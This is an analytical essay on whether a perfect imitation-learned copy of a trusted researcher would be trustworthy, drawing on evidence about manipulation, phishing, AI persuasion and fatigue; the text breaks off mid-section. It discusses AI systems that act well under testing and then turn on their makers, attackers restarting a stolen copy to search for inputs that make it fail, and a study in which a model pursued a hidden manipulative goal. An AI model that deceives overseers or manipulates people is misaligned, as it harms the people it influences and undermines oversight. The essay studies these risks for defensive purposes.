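# Would a Perfect Copy of a Trusted Person Be Trustworthy Enough? Inherited Human Failings and Missing Checks

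## What does it mean to say that a perfect copy is as trustworthy as the person?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act as a particular person or group of people, called the demonstrator, would act. The training data record what the demonstrator saw and then did, and the system learns to predict the actions from the observations. Once its predictions are good enough, its makers can let it respond to new inputs by doing what the demonstrator would probably have done.

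The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which designers write down a score, called the reward, and train a system to make it as high as possible. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that the results can be very bad if the reward departs, even rarely, from what the designers really want. The paper describes a common remedy, penalising the system for straying from a "base policy" trained purely to predict, and reports that all the leading language models of the time relied on it. Pure imitation needs no reward, so designers don't have to define good conduct as long as they can find someone who shows it.

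Proposals of this kind most often involve copying AI safety researchers. Their labour is scarce, and a copy of a good one could carry on the work of making more powerful systems safe. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion from 2019, opens with a proposal to put a group of willing people in a house with a computer, show them things, record what they type, and learn their pattern of response. One participant suggested imitating AI safety researchers and leaving the remaining safety problems to them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar idea, using language models as predictors of the world. The predictor would be given evidence that a researcher had started a project and would then predict what an observer would see a year later, including the results. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes training an imitator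 on recordings of a person's brain as well as their actions, until it amounts to an emulation of that person.

All of this assumes that the copy would deserve the trust the original has earned. Most of the debate about imitation concerns the many ways the engineering could fail, but suppose it succeeds.

### The equivalence argument

Write π(a | h) for the probability that an agent takes action a after history h, where the history is everything the agent has seen and done up to that point. A perfect copy of a person is a system for which

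π_copy(a | h) = π_person(a | h), for every action a and every history h.

Two agents with equal probabilities may still act differently. If the person accepts a certain kind of excuse three times in ten, so does the copy, though perhaps on different occasions. "Every history" is a strong demand because it includes histories that nobody has ever put the person through, as well as clues about the agent's own position. *Just Imitate Humans?* makes the point that if the real people would begin to suspect, after seeing enough odd things, that they were running on a computer, an accurate imitation would begin to suspect it too. Here, "situation" means everything the person or copy has seen when it acts, including what it believes about being watched or punished.

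One common fear is that a system might behave like the researcher throughout testing and then turn on its makers when it sees a chance. A perfect copy would be no more likely to do this than the researcher, because by definition it responds as the researcher would in every situation. Telling beforehand whether a real imitator would differ from the researcher in this way is a serious problem for engineers, but assuming a perfect copy sets that problem aside.

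The argument for trusting the copy then runs like this:

1. Some institution already trusts the person with a task, because it judges the chance of serious misconduct to be acceptably low.
2. In every situation, the copy takes each action with the same probability as the person.
3. An agent affects the rest of the world only through its actions. Whatever goes on inside makes no difference to anyone else until it shows in what the agent does.
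4. So the chance of serious misconduct is the same for the copy, and the institution should trust it with the task too.

A line of probability theory stands behind the last step. Let o_k be what the agent sees after its k-th action, and let μ be the environment, meaning the rule by which the world answers each action. The probability of a whole course of events is a product with two factors for each step:

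P(a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t) = π(a₁ | h₁) μ(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × … × π(a_t | h_t) μ(o_t | h_t, a_t)

When a perfect copy replaces the person, every π factor keeps its value. If every μ factor also keeps its value, then each possible course of events, including any disaster, is exactly as likely as before. The four steps omit this condition on the μ factors, and the argument fails without it.

### What Cohen and Hutter argue, and what they prove

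The best-known defence of imitation on these lines is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), by Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. They begin by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. They conclude that an advanced imitator, which will probably imitate well, will probably do neither. Most of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, the majority of which describe how a subroutine inside the imitator might hijack its behaviour. The hijacking arguments describe failures of imitation, so they don't apply to a perfect copy.

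The historical premise is true, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. People may have failed to take over the world because they didn't want to or because they couldn't, and the record alone doesn't show which. A sceptic in *Just Imitate Humans?* held that people are fairly benign while they have little power over others, but quickly fall out with everyone else once they have a lot. If that is right, the record shows how people behave without the opportunity to take over. The premise about extinction is stronger because it rests on what people want, and anyone who welcomed the end of humanity would be welcoming the death of their own family. Cohen and Hutter claim only that extinction is unlikely, and their argument makes a fair case for that. But an employee can leak secrets, steal, falsify a safety test or give way to a blackmailer without coming anywhere near causing extinction, so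 a laboratory needs to know much more before it decides whether to give a copy its passwords.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) is the mathematical companion to this argument. Earlier theory had covered imitators that practise in worlds that reset, like a driving system that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee for a learner that starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and acts in a world that never resets.

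Their learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model has a weight, which grows when the model predicts the demonstrator's observed choices well. At every step the learner considers only the leading models, those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models with at least as much weight. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. For example, if one of two leading models gives a 70% chance of approving a request and a 30% chance of refusing it, and the other gives 60% and 40%, the learner approves with probability 60% and refuses with probability 30%. With the remaining 10% probability it makes a query, handing the decision to the real demonstrator and learning from the answer. Queries result from disagreement between the leading models, so they become rare as the models come to agree.

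Cohen and colleagues tested this on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if they notice that the pattern of recommendations no longer fits. The learner started with about half a million candidate models. Each run had 32,768 time steps, of which roughly 12,300 would call for a recommendation. Across 20 runs, the learner queried the employee an average of about 487 times per run, or once in every 25 recommendations, and no client quit.

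The general results assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates and that α is well below w, the weight that the true model has at the start. The paper describes these two requirements as the main weaknesses of its results, and the first as unrealistic in many settings. The results that compare whole courses of events also assume that the world is "fair", meaning that it responds to an action in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator's behaviour must not depend on who made the earlier choices either.

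Under these conditions, the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the learner acting alone never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, because it always uses the lowest estimate from those models. Counting queries as well, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ is the current chance of a query. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so θ shrinks towards zero. Multiplying the (1 + θ) factors over t steps leads to the main theorem, that as an event becomes ever less likely under the demonstrator, the bound on its probability under the learner also falls towards zero. The theorem covers any event, so nobody has to list the dangerous ones in advance.

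The bound is extremely loose numerically. It is below 1, and therefore informative, only when the demonstrator's probability of the event is smaller than exp(−(t²s)^⅓), where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12) and |A| is the number of possible actions. For a full run of the travel agency, with equal starting weights on the models, the exponent is about −6 × 10¹⁹. No event that anyone worries about in practice is that improbable. The theorem is more useful as a proof that events unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The bound is not loose for a perfect copy, because θ is zero and each factor is exactly 1, so in a fair world every event has the same probability under the copy as under the person.

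The learner queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain what she would do, and has no reason to query when it is confident that she would do something foolish. The queries are therefore not a safety check on her judgment, though they can easily be mistaken for one. Suppose the demonstrator is a careful researcher, and all the leading models assign a one-in-five chance to her falling for a certain lie. The learner then falls for it one time in five, without querying. A perfect copy has no remaining uncertainty about her, so it makes no queries.

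### Safe enough, and in the same surroundings

A perfect copy of a person is only as trustworthy as that person. A commenter under Wyeth's post described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on anyone else, and argued that a flawless copy of him would be a rogue intelligence. Wyeth answered that there would be copies of many people, and that the decent ones would "band together and enforce norms, exactly like we do now". This may well be true, but the safety would then come from the enforcers, since the executive's copy would still be as dangerous as he is. Their enforcement is an external check, meaning anything outside a person's character that deters, catches or limits bad conduct, such as law, audit, colleagues or restricted access.

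Choosing a better person to copy helps, but only up to a point that depends on the job. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, asked his audience how they would feel about a human with unlimited power over the universe. His own answer was "not great", and he thought giving anyone that much power was dicey. Few jobs involve such power, and whether human-level trust is enough for the jobs people have in mind for copies is a separate question.

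The other difficulty is that the claim leaves out a condition, which is that the world must respond to the copy as it responds to the person. Hubinger and colleagues remark that human behaviour "isn't well-defined in the absence of an environment". They were explaining why a language model must represent the world around an author as well as the author, but the remark applies equally to trust. A reputation for honesty describes how someone behaves in the surroundings where she earned it. Cohen and colleagues state that if the environment treats an imitator differently from the person it imitates, events cannot be expected to unfold in the same way. Real environments do treat them differently. For example, a court can jail the researcher but has no obvious way to jail her copy. A swindler gets perhaps one attempt at deceiving her, but might get thousands at deceiving a system that doesn't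 remember the previous attempt.

It helps to write the risk down. Take the share of an agent's decisions that end in a bad act which nobody stops, and call it uncaught harm. It is a sum over situations s:

uncaught harm = Σ f(s) × b(s) × u(s)

Here f(s) is how often situation s arises, b(s) is the chance that the agent does something bad in it, and u(s) is the chance that nothing stops the act or undoes it in time. (Someone who cared about the size of the damage could also multiply each term by it.) A perfect copy has the same b as the person in every possible situation, but f and u can differ because they depend on the job, the institution and whoever is sending the messages.

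Checks affect this sum in two ways. An auditor who finds a false entry and reverses it lowers u. The auditor can also deter false entries, because a bookkeeper who knows that an audit is coming is in a different situation from one who knows that nobody will ever look, and she may well be more honest in it. If she is, removing the auditor and telling her so will make her conduct worse. Her b for each situation stays the same, but f shifts towards unwatched situations, where b was always higher. Deterrence depends on what the agent believes rather than on which checks are actually in place, so a dead security camera can deter people without catching anyone, and a secret audit can catch people without deterring them.

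As an invented example, suppose a researcher does something bad in 0.1% of ordinary situations and in 20% of situations where someone skilfully manipulates her. In her present job, 0.1% of her decisions involve manipulation, and her institution catches 90% of her bad acts. Her perfect copy works outside the institution, where 10% of its decisions involve manipulation and nothing catches its bad acts.

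| | Person | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad act in an ordinary situation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a bad act under manipulation | 20% | 20% |
| Share of decisions made under manipulation | 0.1% | 10% |
| Bad acts per million decisions | 1,199 | 20,900 |
| Share of bad acts caught | 90% | 0% |
| Uncaught bad acts per million decisions | about 120 | 20,900 |

Uncaught harm rises from about 0.012% of decisions to 2.09%, roughly 174 times as much, even though the first two rows are identical. Greater exposure to manipulation multiplies the harm by about 17.4, and the loss of catching multiplies it by 10. Fixing only one of these problems therefore leaves the copy far worse than the person. The example also leaves out deterrence, which favors the copy. If the researcher cuts more corners when nobody checks, and the copy noticed that nobody was checking, the ordinary rate of 0.1% would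 be too low for the copy.

The formula does not inherently favour the person. If the same copy worked in a closed setting where only 0.01% of its decisions involved manipulation and reviewers caught 99% of its bad acts, its uncaught harm would be about 0.001%, less than a tenth of hers. These numbers are invented, so they cannot show whether a copy would do more or less uncaught harm than the person in real deployments.

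The researcher's good record is a limited guide to how her copy would behave. In 10,000 decisions, she faces manipulation ten times and gives in about twice. She also has about ten ordinary lapses, and her institution catches most of both kinds of failure. An employer who studied her whole career could estimate her rate of ordinary lapses fairly well, but would have almost no evidence that she gives in to manipulation 20% of the time. In the copy's job, manipulation accounts for about 96% of the bad acts.

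## How easily can a careful person be manipulated, and would a copy be easier?

The researcher's one-in-five chance of giving in to skilled manipulation was invented, so it matters how often real people give in. Manipulation here means input that someone else chooses to make a person or copy act against their considered judgment or duties. A copy may be easier to manipulate than the person, because whoever runs it can wipe its memory of a conversation and try again.

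### Wei Dai's argument and the replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, reached a pessimistic view by comparing people with machine learning systems. These systems tend to work well on inputs like those they trained on and can fail badly on others. They also have "adversarial examples", inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make the system fail. Dai saw no reason why human values should be free of these weaknesses, and called the human versions "human safety problems". He had earlier thought of people as having something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison led him to a gloomier picture, in which people behave sensibly only in a small, ill-defined region of possible inputs and behave badly all around it.

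Dai also argued that manipulating people is easier than defending them against manipulation. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted an idea or done what he wanted, and AI systems are good at learning to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to write down that test. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would then miss anything that might improve their moral views.

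One researcher who replied thought the analogy between people and image classifiers was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they don't know, which should warn them when an input is strange. The researcher expected snap judgments about values to go badly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. But explicit reasoning has served people well in conditions very unlike those in which they evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they get right.

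Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But in the shorter run it is often wrong, and perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there at all. He thought there were probably extremely persuasive but false arguments, the equivalent of adversarial examples for explicit reasoning. Intuition and reasoning check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thought this safeguard often works against other people, though cults and Nazism show that it can fail, and he doubted it would work against an AI system searching much harder for weaknesses. The researcher agreed on balance.

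Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose proposals rely on human judgment, granted that people behave badly on some inputs, and thought it much harder to deliberate well than to manipulate someone's values. But he asked what the analogy added, since the details of the problem and the available remedies are quite different from those in machine learning security. Dai answered that the analogy should make us distrust people much more and expect the problem to be much harder to solve.

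So they disagreed mainly about degree, which an analogy can't settle. Measurements can help, at least for the forms of manipulation that researchers can ethically test on people.

### Staff who know that the messages are coming

The largest body of evidence on employees concerns phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. The centre sent each employee about one simulated phishing message a month, drawn from a set of ten. A control group saw only an error page after clicking, while four other groups saw different kinds of training material.

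The share who clicked ranged from 1.8% for the least effective message to 30.8% for the most effective. In the first month 9.7% of the staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. The staff had to take security training every year and knew their employer ran such tests. Those who had finished this training recently did no better than those who had finished it long before. Training given after a click lowered the failure rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points, perhaps because more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds.

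A stricter programme may do better. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a message had to finish a short course before going back to work, and successful attacks halved within six months. But they measured this drop against the first month, and the success rates of their messages ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of messages could explain part of it. Ho and colleagues had a randomly chosen group of untrained employees for comparison, so their more pessimistic result is more reliable for ordinary training.

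### Conversations with a persuader

A phishing message often catches people in a hurry. In a conversation the target has more time to think, but the persuader can also answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes a study in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

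These experiments also partly test Dai's claim that manipulation is easy to optimise. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change minds, then used it to choose among candidate replies. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones, a modest gain for direct optimisation against a measured result. But they were optimising against a large crowd, and nobody has yet reported optimising against one particular person thousands of times, as an attacker with a copy might.

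Changing one's mind because of good evidence is not a failure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish persuasion that respects the target's ability to reason from persuasion that tries to get around it. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants across three countries. On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. It was about equally persuasive either way on that subject, but on health it changed more minds with the instructions. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they do.

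Quizzes with right and wrong answers get closer to manipulation, because a persuader who argues for a wrong answer is misleading people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Participants went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with the humans 35.4% of the time. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, while those Claude was misleading got 55.1%.

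Whether AI persuades better than people do was still unclear at the end of 2025. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found practically no difference overall, though results varied a lot with the model and the setting. Much stronger evidence has since come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters did after coaching. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from how much it could write.

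### From a changed opinion to a broken duty

None of these experiments tried to make a professional act against a duty she took seriously, and ethics committees would rightly object to many such tests. Getting someone to hand over a laboratory's secrets is very different from moving her ten points on a question of public policy, and there are good reasons not to estimate how easy the one is from results on the other.

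One reason is that opinions and actions respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI. In the second of their two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but changed actions mainly among those who already did. This suggests the AI was better at getting people to act on views they already held than at turning them against those views. If so, a researcher who firmly wants to keep a secret should be harder to persuade than these participants were, and one who already half believes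 the public ought to know it may be easier.

The stakes were also tiny. As part of their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did, an impressive margin for such a small decision.

Knowledge and confidence give people only limited protection against manipulation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss a few of them with an AI adviser. The adviser persuaded students less often when they had been more confident, but in the first conversation it still talked 61% of students out of a correct answer that was among their most confident. The questions were deliberately tricky, and about half of all answers were wrong, so the students' confidence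 was less well founded than an expert's confidence in her own field.

The phishing results may be more relevant to a trusted researcher than the opinion studies, because a manipulated person often doesn't think she is betraying anyone. The employee who clicks believes she is dealing with a routine request from her own institution, so her loyalty doesn't stop her. Someone who would never knowingly leak a secret can still pass it to a person she wrongly believes has a right to it. Phishing rates measure carelessness about low-stakes actions, though, and most people would look harder at a request for something valuable. The studies provide good evidence for a rate of several per cent for careless clicks, but they don't establish a rate for serious breaches of duty under skilled pressure.

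### What a restart takes away

People learn from attempts to fool them. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's pull towards wrong answers weakened by about 1.6 points with each question. After a participant had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, overall compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Jones and colleagues told students after each conversation whether their answer was correct. An adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the students it disagreed with in the first round and 35% in the fourth.

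If someone restarts a perfect copy after every conversation, it faces each attempt at manipulation without the wariness a person would gain from earlier attempts. The copy is no more gullible than the person, who would be equally exposed if someone could erase her memory of each failed attempt.

The person can also put off the decision. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months after the comparison with experts, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In their 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Neither result shows what a single night's sleep would do, but both suggest that the influence is strongest at first. A copy that has to answer before the conversation ends always decides at that point.

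She can also ask a friend. Both Liu and colleagues and Jones and colleagues forbade participants to look things up, so their results already come from people cut off from outside help. In that respect, the participants were more like an isolated copy than a researcher who can consult colleagues.

Restarting a copy to erase its memory gives a manipulator little advantage if the copy would never have discovered the deception, because it would have had nothing to learn from even if it remembered everything. When Jones and colleagues gave students no feedback, the students didn't grow wary. An adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

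Restarts can also work against the manipulator, because some manipulation depends on building trust over days or weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants chatted for seven days with partners they believed were human. At the end, 46% complied with a request from an AI partner, compared with 18% for a human one. A copy that starts every morning with no memory of previous days can't form that kind of attachment. It would be hardest to manipulate if it remembered the attempts it had seen through and forgot the friendships, but someone would have to tell the two apart.

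### Three hundred attempts

An employer would probably feel safe with a person who resisted 99% of skilled attempts at manipulation, since few people face more than a handful in a career. But a copy that anyone can restart might face 300 in an afternoon. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

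The calculation depends on independence, and for a restarted copy part of that follows from the definition. Every attempt meets the same starting history, so an earlier refusal can't affect a later answer. If attempt i works with probability pᵢ, and the copy makes its random choices afresh each time, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₃₀₀).

The values of p are uncertain. They all depend on one person's character, and someone who resists one approach is likely to resist others. An average of 1% could mean that everyone gives in to 1% of attempts, or that one person in a hundred gives in to every attempt and the rest never do. In the second case, the chance that any of 300 attempts would succeed on the copy of a randomly chosen person is only 1%, the same as for a single attempt.

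The phishing trial gives a rough test of which picture is more accurate. Ho and colleagues' figures for each message imply an average click rate of 12.7%, with about seven and a half messages per employee. If the same people had clicked every time, only 12.7% of the staff would ever have clicked. The table compares the actual results with those expected if clicks were independent.

| Number of messages clicked | Share of staff | Prediction if everyone had an independent 12.7% risk each time |
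|---|---|---|
| At least one | 56% | about 64% |
| At least two | 25.9% | about 24% |
| At least three | 9.8% | about 6% |
| At least four | 3.5% | about 1% |

Assuming that clicks are independent gives predictions fairly close to the results. Fewer people clicked at least once than predicted, and more clicked three or four times, as expected if some employees are more susceptible than others. The gap would widen over hundreds of attempts, because the people who had not yet been fooled would increasingly be the resistant ones. So 95% is too high for the copy of a randomly chosen person, even if 1% is the right average. Choosing carefully whom to copy could lower the risk further, but a clean record is weak evidence of resistance, because someone with exactly the average risk would have had a 36% chance of finishing the trial without clicking.

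An attacker who chooses his attempts well can do better than these figures suggest. Some failures are random lapses, which a second copy facing the same input would probably not repeat. The attacker can wait for one by sending the same message repeatedly. Others are triggered failures, which a particular situation reliably causes. To find one, he has to vary the message and watch how the copy responds, and restarts let him do this without putting it on its guard. Dai's point about optimisation applies most strongly here, because the attacker can measure, adjust and try again on exactly the same mind.

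### Defenders can rehearse too

The copy's makers can use restarts as well. Before giving it a job, they can stage thousands of attacks on it, which they couldn't do with a person who remembers the last one. Suppose the copy resists 300 varied attempts. A copy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test about 5% of the time, so the makers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. That isn't enough against an attacker who also has 300 attempts. To hold his chance of success to 5%, the rate would have to be below about 0.017%, and showing this with the same confidence would take roughly 17,500 rehearsals without a failure. The makers can run that many on software, but it is harder to make the rehearsals resemble what a real attacker would try, and resisting weak attacks proves very little.

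When a rehearsal exposes a weakness, the makers can't train it away and still have a perfect copy, but they can change the conditions the copy works under. They might give it a record of past attempts, make it wait before acting on unusual requests, or split a task among several copies so that none can give everything away. They can also limit the number of attempts. If the institution blocks a sender after ten failures, a sender with a 1% chance per attempt has less than a 10% chance of ever succeeding, provided that the institution recognises the failures as attacks and the sender can't return under another name.

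Warnings are a promising example of such a change. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked with an AI agent that was trying to shift their beliefs, and some of them saw live notices pointing out its manipulative tactics. The notices reduced movement towards the agent's goal by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale. This counts against the strongest version of Dai's claim, because software evidently can tell some manipulation from ordinary conversation well enough to be useful. But a determined attacker would look for messages that trigger no warning, and he could use the notices to test them.

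How well this works depends on who controls the restarts. If the makers do, they can rehearse freely, while an attacker gets only a few attempts, which the makers can count. But an attacker who steals the copy can practise on it in private for as long as he likes. He then needs only one live attempt, and the same method should work on every other copy of that person in the same situation.

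## Would a copy get tired and reason in its own favour?

People also fail when nobody is manipulating them, because they are tired or want something to be true. A perfect copy has both weaknesses wherever the person has them. Its makers can do a lot about the tiredness but much less about the wishful reasoning.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence on tired professionals comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings made over 50 days by eight judges with an average of 22.5 years of experience. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, with breaks for a snack and lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, but the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges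 fall back on the easier decision, which is to leave the prisoner in prison. Refusals did take less time, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for approvals.

A fall from 65% to almost nothing is suspiciously large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that the effect is more than twice the size psychologists conventionally call large. Twenty-three laboratories had recently tested for the kind of mental depletion that might explain it and found an effect close to zero.

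Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but Glöckner notes that they didn't report whether it was as steep.

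Glöckner's own objection is about when judges stop to eat. A judge who never tires might still put off a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Granting a request takes longer than refusing one, so the cases put off are more often those that will succeed. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, 46% of the cases heading for refusal still fit into the session, but only 12% of those heading for approval do. If 36% of all cases merit approval, only about 13% of those that fit do, although the judge's standards haven't changed. He estimated that such planning could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how well judges can guess the length of the next case. Some of the original fall is still unexplained.

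Newer data from the same setting show a smaller decline. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, in which the approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The decline appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and they found little sign that judges were aiming at a particular session length. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Still, some decline is probably real. It also did harm, because Meier and colleagues estimate that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison. They can't tell whether tiredness, hunger or bad mood caused the decline.

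### Doctors and nurses over a shift

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers two million visits to 317 doctors in the Israeli army. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at eight in the morning and 8.0% at four in the afternoon. Exemptions from duties fell until noon, recovered after lunch and fell again. But antibiotic prescriptions and referrals for back X-rays showed no consistent trend, although some earlier researchers had found that antibiotic prescriptions rose through the day.

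This study's weakness is that it uses time of day as a stand-in for tiredness. A soldier who wakes up with a fever probably goes to the clinic in the morning, so afternoon patients may need sick leave less often.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by studying nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where shifts overlap in the early afternoon. At that point, some nurses have worked for about six and a half hours and taken 26 calls, while others have worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups draw calls from the same queue, more or less at random. Before they had access to the data, the researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent and would fall back more often on their own usual rating. Neither happened to any noticeable degree. A second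 comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, showed small differences in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

The full data set covered 231,076 calls, though the comparison between shifts used fewer than 10,000. In the full set, nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. Andersson and colleagues attributed this difference mainly to the kinds of call that come in at different hours, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

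Their study deserves more weight than the others because of its design. Over an ordinary working day, a careful professional's judgment probably gets only slightly worse, if at all, though the parole boards may be an exception. Severe exhaustion does more harm. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one that capped shifts at about 16 hours.

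### How software could get tired

If a person makes more mistakes late in a long session, a perfect copy of her will too, even though nothing in the machine wears out. The copy acts with the probabilities the person would have after the same history, and that history includes the hours of work just done. Suppose a researcher misses 2% of the bugs in a program during her first hour and 6% in her tenth. Her copy will also miss 6% in its tenth hour.

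How tired she is also depends on things that never reach the record, such as how she slept. Suppose she arrives exhausted one morning in five, and on those mornings starts out missing 6% of bugs instead of 2%. When the copy starts work, its record doesn't yet show which kind of morning it is, so it misses 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. If it then misses a bug, that mistake enters the record. Mistakes are more common on bad mornings, so the probability that this is one rises from 20% to 43%, and the chance of missing the next bug rises to 3.7%. A chance mistake can therefore make the copy act more as she does on a bad morning. The copy is still imitating her exactly, because anyone predicting her from the same record would have to reason in the same way.

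Whoever runs the copy can avoid most of this by choosing where it starts, which no employer can do with a person. They can begin each session with a history in which she has slept well and just sat down to work, stop after an hour, and begin again. In the sum for uncaught harm, this brings f, the frequency of a situation, close to zero for every situation in which she is tired.

A fresh copy has to rely on notes, so it understands a problem less well than a researcher who has spent five hours on it. It also lacks any wariness it would have picked up from attempts to manipulate it earlier in the session. The best session length therefore depends on how quickly she tires, which is far easier to measure with a copy. The parole researchers couldn't have one judge decide the same prisoner's case both fresh and at the end of a session, but the copy's makers can give it the same program from both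 starting points, with everything else equal. Telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one with reasonable confidence would take about 3,800 runs from each starting point.

Tiredness is therefore the easiest of a copy's inherited failings to avoid, as long as its makers control the state it starts in. Someone who steals the copy can choose to start it tired from a sleepless night.

### Wanting a conclusion to be true

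Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. Their wishes still affect which memories they search for, which rules of inference they apply, and how hard they look for flaws in a piece of evidence. Each step may look reasonable, so they feel objective. Wanting to be accurate, which Kunda treated as a separate motive, tends to make people think more carefully.

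In one of her earlier experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the warning didn't concern, consumption made no such difference.

The effect is easier to measure when people have money at stake and an opponent. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same file, took opposite sides and bargained over a settlement, losing money if they failed to agree. Before bargaining, they guessed what a judge would award and earned a bonus if they were close. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than their opponents.

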